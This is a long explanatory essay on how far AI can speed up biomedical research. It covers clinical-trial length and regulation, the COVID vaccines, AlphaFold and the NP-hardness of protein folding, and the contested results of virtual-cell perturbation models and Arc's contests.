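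Her evidence comes mainly from how drugs fail. Of 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, 54% failed, with 57% of the failures due to lack of benefit and 17% due to safety, according to Deep Phenotype, the newsletter of Koller's company. AstraZeneca began demanding stronger evidence about drug targets, whether enough of the drug reached the tissue, and which patients to treat. The share of its candidates that completed Phase III successfully then rose from 4% to 19%. AstraZeneca reported that most of its remaining failures came from wrong ideas about the disease.

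A drug can also fail to help because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, or because the trial was too small, so the 57% overstates how often the target was wrong. Koller acknowledges this in the companion notes, and also describes an earlier problem that companies largely solved. In 1991, about 40% of failures happened because the body absorbed a drug poorly or cleared it too quickly. Companies introduced fast laboratory tests for this, and by 2000 the share was about 10%.

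Koller thinks AI improves quickly where feedback is fast, cheap and accurate. A programmer can run code and find out within seconds whether it works. Insilico chose TNIK as a drug target in 2019 and may have to wait until 2029 to learn whether it was a good choice. Animal tests give quicker feedback, but for some diseases that feedback is poor. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients.

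Companies have responded to this uncertainty by concentrating on familiar targets. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, and the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen from about 100 before the pandemic to 30.

The same notes estimate how much AI could shorten the time from drug candidate to market, which they put at 108 months. That total includes 54 months for treating and following patients in Phases II and III, 26 for running the trials, 16 for regulatory review and 12 for preparing for human trials. The estimate assumes that AI could remove 40% to 60% of the time spent running trials and 10% to 25% of the preparation time, while the other stages would take as long as before. That would save 11% to 17% of the total, making the process at most 1.21 times as fast.

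This seems too pessimistic as an upper limit. The 54 months include time spent enrolling patients, because the first patients start treatment before enrollment ends. Rentosertib patients take the drug for 12 weeks in Phase IIa or 52 weeks in Phase III. These periods add up to about 15 months, and much of the remaining time is spent finding patients.

### Ways to shorten a trial

A simple formula separates the parts of a trial's length:

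trial length = *N* / (*s* × *r*) + *F*

Here *N* is the number of patients, *s* the number of trial centres, *r* the number of patients each centre enrols per month, and *F* the time the last patient must spend in the trial. Rentosertib's Phase III trial has 320 patients at 47 centres and 12 months of treatment. If the trial takes 37 months, enrolment takes up 25 of them, and each centre enrols about one patient every four months.

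In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that better AI-designed drugs might cut clinical trials to about a year. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei had confused a drug's chance of success with the speed of the trial. Being more confident that a drug works does not make patients enrol sooner or their disease progress faster.

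She is right about confidence, but a drug that works much better does need a smaller trial. If rentosertib's effect were twice as large as planned for, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients, about 80. Enrolment would then take about 6 months and the trial about 18. Some drugs do have large effects, and Chang cites daraxonrasib, a cancer drug that raised median survival from 6.7 months to 13.2. Researchers can also stop a trial early when interim results are overwhelming, although Teslo does not think this is a general solution.

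The need to detect side effects limits how small a trial can be. If none of *n* treated patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With 80 treated patients, researchers could miss a serious harm that affects almost 4% of people, and with 3,000 they could miss one that affects 0.1%.

Osteoporosis shows why better drug candidates alone may not be enough. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease, rats without ovaries, and 84% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

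A validated biomarker, a bodily measurement that is a good proxy for a later health outcome, would shorten *F* by letting researchers measure a drug's effect earlier. Osteoporosis researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures, but Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept that substitute. She blames scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow approval process, and thinks the science was already good enough. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, blood levels of a collagen protein fell most in patients whose lung capacity improved. That protein might serve as a biomarker if larger trials confirm the link.

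Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at Merck, is more cautious about the scientific side. He recalls that his colleagues wanted a lot of evidence before they would cancel a drug because of a biomarker, and regulators want considerably more.

Companies can run trials in parallel, and Insilico has produced 31 preclinical candidates, eight of which are in Phase I. But trials of drugs for the same disease compete for patients. In a sample of 114 British trials, only 31% met their original recruitment target. The average recruitment period for industry's Phase III trials lengthened from about 13 months to 18 between 2008 and 2019.

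Trials can share patients to some extent. During the pandemic, the British RECOVERY trial compared several COVID-19 treatments with a single group receiving usual care. Within about 100 days it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

In the United States, a company must apply to the FDA before starting Phase I, and an ethics board also reviews the trial. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and the company only notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that trials start about twice as fast there. Insilico ran some of rentosertib's first human tests in Australia and New Zealand.

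Amodei wants regulators to prepare for many drugs that work very well "out of the blue" and to lower the requirements for them. Teslo would prefer more early trials, started faster, because AI models need data from people to improve. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh doubts that AI itself will remove much of the delay. He told Primack and Rychlewski that he expected it to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

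### What the COVID-19 vaccines showed

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best available test of how far these delays can shrink. Moderna finalised its vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, Phase III began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised emergency use on 18 December. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years.

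The vaccine would have arrived only two days earlier if an AI system had designed it instantly. That figure understates the human work behind the design, which relied on years of research into related coronaviruses and mRNA. But the comparison shows how much work remains once a design is finished.

Most of the time saved came from changes in how institutions worked. The US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, Moderna prepared each phase while the previous one was running, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people in under three months. Most of the remaining fixed time was the four weeks between doses and the two months of follow-up that the FDA required for at least half of participants.

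Biology also helped, because the virus was spreading fast, symptoms appeared within days of infection, and the vaccine worked extremely well. Moderna's main analysis included only 196 cases of illness, 185 of them in the placebo group. A drug for a slowly progressing disease would not have these advantages, even with the same money and urgency.

Rentosertib's timeline gives a rough idea of how quickly a drug for such a disease could be developed. If discovery still took 18 months and preparation 12, but Phase I took 3 months, Phase IIa 6, Phase III 18, and the gaps between them totalled 3, the project would take 60 months instead of 122, with no improvement in AI. Phase III would need about 200 centres instead of 47, which would be expensive but biologically possible.

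AI would also matter more in that faster system. Cutting discovery time to zero would shorten the project from 60 months to 42, making it 1.43 times as fast instead of 1.17 times. Together, the two changes would make the project 2.9 times as fast as the real one, still far short of a tenfold speedup.

How much further the time could fall depends on the disease and on what doctors have to measure.

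| Condition | Outcome | Time to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Clear skin | 16 weeks |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | Lung capacity | 52 weeks |
| Osteoporosis | Fractures | 3 to 5 years |
| Ageing | Length of healthy life | Decades |

These times depend partly on which outcomes regulators choose to accept. Teslo expects that if AI improves drug candidates while trials stay slow, investors will favour diseases whose trials give quick results. Something similar has already happened in cancer research. The FDA accepts early measurements in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 analysis by Budish, Roin and Williams found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.

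## Protein structure, a hard problem that gave way

Insilico's design of rentosertib relied on a published shape for its target protein, TNIK. Working out a protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in a blind contest about as accurately as experiments measure them. Researchers had been working on this problem for fifty years. Some had proved that simplified versions of it have no efficient general solution, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

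A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, made from 20 kinds. A gene specifies their order, which is called the protein's sequence. In the cell the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Experiments in the 1960s showed that many small proteins refold to the same shape after being unfolded, so the sequence must contain the information needed to determine the shape. Measuring a protein's shape is much harder than reading its sequence. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), biologists knew billions of sequences but the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins.

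### Levinthal's count

In a 1969 talk, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal considered a protein of 150 amino acids. The chain can rotate at two places in each amino acid, which makes 300 rotations. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, put the number of possible shapes at 10³⁰⁰, which is what ten settings for each rotation would give:

10 × 10 × … × 10 (300 times) = 10³⁰⁰

A computer that checked a trillion of a protein's possible shapes a second would need 10²⁸⁸ seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet proteins fold within seconds, and Levinthal estimated that they could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time. People later called this Levinthal's paradox, although he suggested an answer in the same talk. He proposed that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which guide the rest. He also doubted that the final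 shape had to be the one with the lowest energy.

Proteins fold quickly in nature, but programmers had no similarly fast way to compute their shapes. A direct simulation has to recalculate the forces on every atom about every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds of simulated time. At a million steps per second, simulating one second of folding would take about 30 years, and any error in the forces could still lead to the wrong shape.

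### Proofs that folding is NP-hard

A cleverer search might not need to check every shape. To judge whether such a search exists, computer scientists ask how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein* (Unger and Moult, 1993) gives an example with *n* = 100 and a microsecond per step. A method that takes *n*⁵ steps finishes in under three hours, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁶ years.

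NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of *n*. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

Unger and Moult proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in a simple model of proteins. In their model, each amino acid fills one cell of a three-dimensional grid, neighbours in the chain fill neighbouring cells, and the energy depends on the type and distance of each pair. They started from a puzzle known to be hard, arranging objects in a row so that strongly linked ones end up close together. They represented each object by an amino acid and joined these with loops of inert amino acids, long enough to allow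 any order. They then set the energies so that any fold with an object outside the row had a high energy. The lowest-energy fold of this artificial protein solves the puzzle, so a fast method for finding that fold would also solve the puzzle quickly.

Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, proved a similar result using the kind of energy formula chemists use. They also warned against relying on Levinthal's count, because a huge number of possibilities does not make a problem hard. For example, a map has exponentially many routes, yet there is a quick way to find one that uses every road exactly once, while finding one that visits every town exactly once is NP-hard.

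Unger and Moult concluded that no general method could find the lowest-energy shape for every sequence, and that programs should instead imitate the steps by which real proteins fold. Decades of attempts had also failed, so computation seemed unlikely to solve the problem. Naam later used protein folding as an example of the exponentially hard problems he expected to slow down AI.

### The contest

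In 1994 the same John Moult led a group of scientists in starting a contest called CASP, because some published successes had turned out to be "predictions" of shapes their makers already knew. Every two years, the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not released. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured shapes without knowing who made them. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, who were assessors in 2020, explain the main score:

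score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position when the two shapes are laid over each other, *P*₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 77.5. A score around 20 means the prediction is mostly random, a score around 50 means the overall fold is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from laboratory data.

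Early results were poor, and the *New York Times* headlined its 1997 report "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores improved for a few contests, then changed little from 2002 to 2016. An observer in 2016 could reasonably have cited protein folding as evidence for the complexity brake.

*Starting at Go* recounts that by about 2010 researchers had begun to turn from pure physics to statistical evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species keep nearly the same shape even when their sequences have drifted far apart. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many species are probably in contact. But if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. New statistical methods separated the direct links from the indirect ones by analysing all pairs at once, and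 neural networks then did this better. In 2018 the best scores on the hardest targets rose from about 40 to over 60, and DeepMind's first AlphaFold won that year's prediction contest.

AlphaFold 2, a completely different program, had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. The table compares it with the best other team on each measure. The error figures come from Jumper and colleagues, and the TM-scores from *Protein Structure Prediction*. The TM-score also measures similarity, and a perfect match scores 1.

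| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best other team |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Average TM-score, all 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 targets with no usable template | 0.84 | 0.61 |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so the typical backbone error was smaller than a carbon atom. The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the team was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues could check for cheating with a protein whose shape they had spent almost a decade trying to work out from their own X-ray data. There was no known structure to leak, and they solved it readily by starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction.

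### How AlphaFold 2 works

The program first searches databases, one of which covers about 2.2 billion sequences, for relatives of the protein. It lines the relatives up in a grid, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It also sets up a table with an entry for every pair of positions, to store information about how the two lie relative to each other.

The grid and the pair table then pass through 48 processing blocks. In each block, the network uses columns of the grid that change together to update the pair table, and the pair table affects how the network weighs the grid. The network also adjusts the pair table so that its entries could describe a real object. If amino acid A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C, so the network uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third.

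The last stage produces the shape by treating each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starting them all at the same point, and moving and turning them into place. The pieces can pass through positions that would break a real chain, which makes it easier to fix one part without disturbing the rest. The whole network then runs again several times, using its previous output as an extra input. It also estimates its own accuracy. Across 10,795 protein chains, this estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy, so researchers have a fair idea of which predictions to distrust.

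DeepMind trained the network on measured protein shapes released by April 2018. It then had the network predict about 350,000 more, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on these and the measured shapes. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

The program still depends heavily on evolutionarily related sequences. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30, and finding more than about 100 adds little accuracy.

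The other 145 entries in the contest could use the same public protein structures and sequences, so by 2020 data were no longer the bottleneck. DeepMind's lead came from the design of its network and perhaps from its money and computers. Lupas and colleagues wondered whether the problem had been too hard for the human mind. The network succeeded before anyone had completed a theory of folding, which supports Cannon's objection that understanding does not have to precede building.

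### What the training data cost

The measured shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that opened in 1971. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the archive's American branch, assumes that redoing an average structure would cost $100,000. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* puts AlphaFold 2's training set at about 170,000 proteins. At that price, redoing them all would cost $17 billion, which is probably too high because the archive was smaller at the April 2018 cut-off for the training data. A 2017 Rutgers University analysis put the cost of replacing the whole archive at $12 billion. A fair estimate is therefore $12 billion to $17 billion, not counting the sequences.

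These are replacement costs, and the original work may have cost more, since early structures took far more labour. But biologists measured the shapes for their own research, so the data cost DeepMind almost nothing.

The 11 days of training thus followed 47 years of collecting data. More intelligence in 1993 would probably not have produced AlphaFold 2, because biologists knew only hundreds of shapes and tens of thousands of sequences, according to Unger and Moult. But a field has to collect this data only once, and every later prediction benefits. The archive also keeps growing. Laboratories submitted more than 20,000 new structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB, which would cost about $2 billion at the same price.

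### Why the proofs did not stop it

The proofs from the 1990s are still correct. They establish worst-case hardness, meaning that no known efficient method solves every instance, but AlphaFold 2 does not need to solve every instance.

Natural proteins are not worst cases. Unger and Moult themselves said that evolution may have kept only sequences that fold easily, and Levinthal had guessed that a random chain would probably have no unique fold. Ngo and Marks wrote that an efficient program would have to exploit properties of proteins that their artificial chains lacked. Biologists can also work with an approximate answer, such as a shape that is off by less than the width of an atom.

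Most importantly, DeepMind worked on a different problem from the one in the hardness proofs. The proofs are about finding a protein's lowest-energy shape from its sequence and an energy formula. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, and it also uses the sequences of related proteins. It did not need to imitate the folding process, which was the approach Unger and Moult had advised.

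Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the fullest general case of this kind. It disputes every step of the argument that most important problems are NP-hard or worse, so that even a very capable AI could solve only slightly larger instances than people can, for slightly larger rewards. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, yet programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and found a tour within 0.05% of the shortest possible length for 1,904,711 cities. A small advantage can also be worth a lot. By the standard rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Finally, an AI that needs more computing power can often get it.

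These escapes are not always available. Cryptographers choose problems that seem hard in typical instances as well as in the worst case. Branwen replies that spies usually get around good encryption by stealing keys or exploiting faulty software. That works because the spy needs only the message, but a scientist may have no way around the mathematical problem.

The best answer to Branwen's essay accepts nearly all of it but points to a different shortage, that of suitable data and feedback. Shaywitz, who was writing about drug research and not replying to Branwen, argues that AI does best when it has enough relevant observations, a clear objective, and the fast, accurate feedback that Koller emphasised. Protein structure prediction had all three. Folding also works so similarly across species that data from bacteria help with human proteins, whereas findings about brain diseases transfer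 badly between species. On this view, AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about how AI will do on problems where data are scarce or the measurements are poor proxies for what researchers want to know.

This is consistent with Branwen's conclusion that anyone who wants to set limits on AI must analyse data and resources in much more detail. A lack of good data is a much better reason to expect slow progress in biology than an NP-hardness proof, which is a poor one.

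### Motion, binding and unfamiliar molecules

Lupas and colleagues thought AlphaFold 2 had solved the basic problem for most proteins that have a stable shape. They listed many questions it left open, including how a protein reaches its shape, how it moves, and what it binds to.

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, which makes them a good test of whether a program has learned how sequences determine shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers generated about 300,000 AlphaFold structures for 92 such proteins. Both folds of each protein were in the training data, but the program found the alternative for only 35%. It succeeded for one of seven proteins whose alternative fold was not in the training data, though seven is too few to show much of a difference. AlphaFold 2 also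 sometimes predicted shapes that contradicted strong evolutionary signals in its input, which is more telling because it suggests that the program was reproducing shapes it had memorised.

Drug designers care more about binding. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and rivals such as Chai-1 and Boltz predict the structure of a protein together with the small molecule attached to it, a task called co-folding. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, published in 2026, tested four such programs on 2,600 combinations newer than their training data. A prediction counted as correct if the molecule was within 2 Å of its measured position and made mostly the right contacts with the protein. The less a combination resembled something in the training data, the less often the programs predicted it correctly.

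Co-folding programs are still useful. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows*, which reviews this test and another, reports that co-folding beats older docking software in favourable cases but struggles with drug-like molecules that are rare in the training data, as new drugs often are. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (November 2026) found that Boltz-2, one of the newer programs, also poorly represents the range of positions that a protein and its bound molecule move through.

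A model can do poorly on such tests and still be useful in practice. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites earlier findings that AlphaFold 2's predicted protein structures were worse than measured ones for reproducing the known positions of bound molecules. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new binding molecules, they found about as many with each, and of similar quality.

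If finding a protein's shape takes six months by experiment and an hour by prediction, the acceleration factor for that step is about 4,400. DeepMind went on to predict shapes for the whole set of human proteins. The effect on a drug project is much smaller, because researchers cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein helps patients.

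## Predicting how a cell responds

A drug that blocks one protein can change the activity of many genes, because the rest of the cell adjusts. Those adjustments help determine whether a diseased cell recovers. Biologists therefore want a "virtual cell", a model that uses a cell's normal gene activity to predict how a proposed perturbation, such as a drug, would change it.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, wants such models to replace some laboratory experiments. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes how researchers could screen thousands of perturbations on a computer and test only the most promising in real cells. Arc hopes to repeat AlphaFold's success, but results so far are much weaker.

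### Turning genes down and counting RNA

Most of the data come from a method called Perturb-seq. Researchers give a dish of cells a mixture of genetic instructions, each of which turns one gene down (or, in some experiments, up). The dose is low enough that a typical cell receives only one instruction. Some days later, they separate the cells and label each cell's RNA with a barcode unique to that cell. Cells make RNA copies of their active genes, so counting the copies shows how active each gene was. Sequencing also shows which instruction each cell received.

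Measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody can compare the same cell before and after. Researchers instead average the measurements from all the cells that received the same instruction and compare that average with control cells, in which no gene was turned down. The simplest prediction, like this average, is a list of nearly 20,000 numbers, one for each gene.

Averages over few cells are noisy. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced an influential early model. One of the datasets it used has just over 170,000 cells for 1,092 perturbations, or about 156 cells per perturbation. Arc later measured about 1,000 cells per perturbation.

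### Seven models against simple arithmetic

Several groups have built "foundation models" of the cell, modeled on large language models. They first train a network on millions of undisturbed cells, hoping that it learns how genes relate to one another, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of perturbations. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, August 2025). It compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models (GEARS and CPA) with deliberately crude methods.

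| Task | Data | Crude methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of changing two genes at once | 124 pairs in leukaemia cells | No change; adding the two single effects | All seven models had larger errors than addition |
| Find pairs whose joint effect is surprising | The same pairs | No change | No model did better |
| Predict the effect of a gene not perturbed in training | Three datasets from two cell lines | Average response; a linear model | No model did consistently better |

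For the pairs, the models trained on all 100 single perturbations and half of the double ones, then predicted the other half. The additive method used only the single perturbations:

prediction for A and B together = *y*ₐ + *y*ᵦ − *y*₀

Here *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ are a gene's activity after each single perturbation, and *y*₀ is its activity in control cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is 5 in control cells, 6 after perturbation A and 5.5 after B, the predicted activity after A and B together is 6.5. The models did worse than this method, even though they had information about pairs that it lacked.

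Adding the effects of two separate perturbations cannot predict when their joint effect will differ from the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors looked at 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs and found 5,035 cases, about 4%, in which it clearly did. The deep models were no better at finding these cases than a method that always predicts no change from the control. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave much the same prediction whichever gene the researchers had perturbed.

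The third task covered five of the models, because CPA is not designed for it and scFoundation needed genes that were missing from the data. A linear model that used perturbations measured in a different cell line consistently beat all the other methods. Perturbation data, even from the wrong kind of cell, thus helped more than training on millions of unperturbed cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. They acknowledged using only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and not removing perturbations that might not have worked. But other groups found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia at Pfizer reported a simple method that beat the best deep models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). *Systema*, a benchmark also published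 in August 2025, found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

### The dispute over metrics

Critics answered that the tests were at fault. A typical perturbation noticeably changes only a small share of genes, so a score that counts all genes equally is mostly noise.

Suppose a perturbation changes 30 of 10,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise is 0.1 units per gene. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 130, with 30 from the changed genes and 100 from noise. A model that predicts all 30 changes but is off by 0.06 units on every gene has a total error of 136. It scores worse than predicting no change, even though it has found the changes a biologist would want to know about. On the 30 changed genes alone, its error would be about 0.4, compared with 30.3 for predicting no change.

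The same problem affects training. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that when the data are mostly noise, a model can keep its error low by predicting nearly the same average response for every perturbation. Giving more weight to genes whose expression changes improved the models' performance.

The most direct reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (October 2025), proposes testing each metric before using it to test a model. A useful metric should score a near-ideal answer, built from a duplicate of the real data, much better than an uninformative one. Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, the usual squared error often failed this check, while metrics based on ranking or weighting the genes passed. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average response, the linear model and the prediction of no change.

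This reply weakens the 2025 finding but does not overturn it. The *Nature Methods* comparison used averaged data from the 1,000 most active genes, which reduces noise, and its overall result for pairs was the same when it looked only at the genes that changed most. In the reply, deep models beat addition only "in some cases". Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2025) also pointed out in a workshop talk that scoring only the genes that changed does not penalize a model for wrongly predicting changes in the rest.

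Researchers were still divided in 2026. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concluded that "the jury is still out" and that the right metric depends on what the prediction is for. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported in July that a method without a neural network did at least as well as deep models on four datasets. The task in that paper was somewhat different: predicting how a known stimulus would affect a group of cells not yet exposed to it.

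### Arc's two contests

Arc released its own model, State, in June 2025. One part of State learned from 167 million undisturbed cells how to represent a cell, and another learned from more than 100 million perturbed cells in 70 cell lines how perturbations change that representation, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026). In the same month, Arc announced the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual contest modelled on CASP, the protein-folding contest that AlphaFold won.

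The 2025 contest asked teams to predict the effects of turning down genes in one line of human embryonic stem cells, after training their models on other perturbations in the same cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc reported that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines" on all its metrics. Almost every entry had a higher average error than the baseline. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams largely ignored that metric. Competitors also found that exaggerating the size of every predicted change raised their score on another metric.

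The winner of the Virtual Cell Challenge, a team from the company BioMap Research, combined a deep network with ordinary statistics because, it said, purely AI-based approaches did not reliably beat the statistics. The biotechnology company Turbine came 15th with a regression method from 1970, as it explained in *How did we get a regression model to the top*. Lapierre wrote in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the contest "didn't quite work out as most people hoped".

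Arc made the task harder in 2026. Many of the cells that matter most in medicine are difficult or impossible to perturb, including rare cell types and diseased cells that change when grown in a dish. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) therefore asked for the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell lines whose responses no team had seen. Arc supplied only measurements of the undisturbed cells, but teams could use any other data they had. The final score averaged six metrics, each scaled in the same way:

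score = (*m* − *m*₀) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Here *m* is the model's result on the metric, *m*₀ is the result of predicting the average response every time, and *m*₁ is the result of repeating the experiment on real cells. A model that could fully replace the experiment would therefore score 1.

| Entry | Main source of perturbation data | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina (1st) | Its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines | 0.440 |
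| FlowState (2nd) | Public data from 128 studies | 0.335 |
| Xaira's X-team (3rd) | Its own and outside data | 0.326 |
| VenusCell, built largely by AI agents (102nd) | 13 public datasets | 0.220 |

The first three rows come from DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the results. Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas for the win. The winner's lead over second place was five times the gap between second and seventh, which suggests that more data helped. But FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, beat Xaira using only public data and no ready-made foundation model. Xaira's foundation model had trained on more than 37 million cells.

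AI agents produced the fourth entry with little human help. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they ran 4,550 experiments over 34 days for about $7,700. Arc returned only two official scores a day, so the agents built a proxy. The first version had a correlation of just 0.24 with the official score. The campaign's largest gain came after a researcher noticed that one of the six metrics had stayed at zero and the agents revised the proxy to measure progress on it. Later versions reached a correlation of up to 0.88. The agents more than doubled their initial score of 0.104 on the contest's practice cell lines, and most of the large gains followed better testing or feedback rather than a new type of model.

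The top teams all relied on data from perturbation experiments. Public datasets already covered most of the 300 genes in other cell lines (277 of them in one leukaemia line), so teams started from those results and adjusted them to the new cells. Even Xaira combined its foundation model's output with data from existing experiments.

Arc analyzed the ten leading models on the practice lines and found that their predictions varied too little between cell lines. When researchers turn down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Some of this gap may come from noise, which makes real responses look less alike than they are. The models also predicted too many changes. In the real cells, 22 to 44 genes typically changed significantly, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. Even if those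 500 included every gene that really changed, about nine in ten would be wrong.

### How much of the 2025 finding still holds

At least one deep model now beats a simple baseline. On 1 December 2026 Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a language model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned on 15,905 perturbations. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) tested it against eight other methods, including State, GEARS and scGPT, on genes, drugs, patients and cell types left out of training. It captured 49% of the signal that a perfect model could capture, compared with 33% for the baseline of predicting the average response. The best earlier model with similarly broad coverage captured 31%, less than the baseline.

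CellGemma succeeded partly because its design includes the baseline. It predicts how a response differs from the average, so it does not have to learn the average as well.

The 2025 study's broader lesson has held up better. Its most accurate method used simple statistics to apply the effects of perturbations measured in one cell line to another, and four of the top five teams in the 2026 contest relied mainly on more elaborate versions of this method. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that current models add little information beyond a direct measurement in another cell line.

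CellGemma has also passed a more practical test, which shows that a model can be useful for choosing experiments long before it can replace them. DeepMind and its partners used it to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds it favoured had this effect and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines.

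### Two hundred million pairs

Biologists cannot simply measure every response and skip the prediction. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the number of possible pairs is:

20,000 × 19,999 / 2 ≈ 200 million

The table shows how many cells researchers would need at 1,000 per condition, the number Arc used in 2025. The third row assumes 100 cell types, three doses, three time points, and both healthy and diseased cells, which multiplies the number of conditions by 1,800.

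| What to measure | Conditions | Cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene, in one cell type | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Every pair, in one cell type | 200 million | 200 billion |
| Every pair, with type, dose, time and disease | 360 billion | 360 trillion |
| Every set of three genes, in one cell type | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 quadrillion |

The largest collections are tiny by comparison. Arc Institute's atlas holds more than 300 million cells, many of them undisturbed. The institute considers data the biggest barrier to an accurate virtual cell, so it plans over a billion cell experiments. A billion cells would cover a million conditions, or 0.5% of the pairs in a single cell type. The 360 trillion cells in the third row are about ten times the number in a human body.

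Cheaper sequencing will help with part of this. Markov Bio calculates in an essay on the future of biomedical research that the price of sequencing has halved about every two years since 2010. If that continued, the sequencing budget for a billion cells today would pay for 200 billion in about 15 years, but it would take about 37 years to reach 360 trillion. More intelligence alone would not supply the missing measurements, though it might show which ones researchers don't need.

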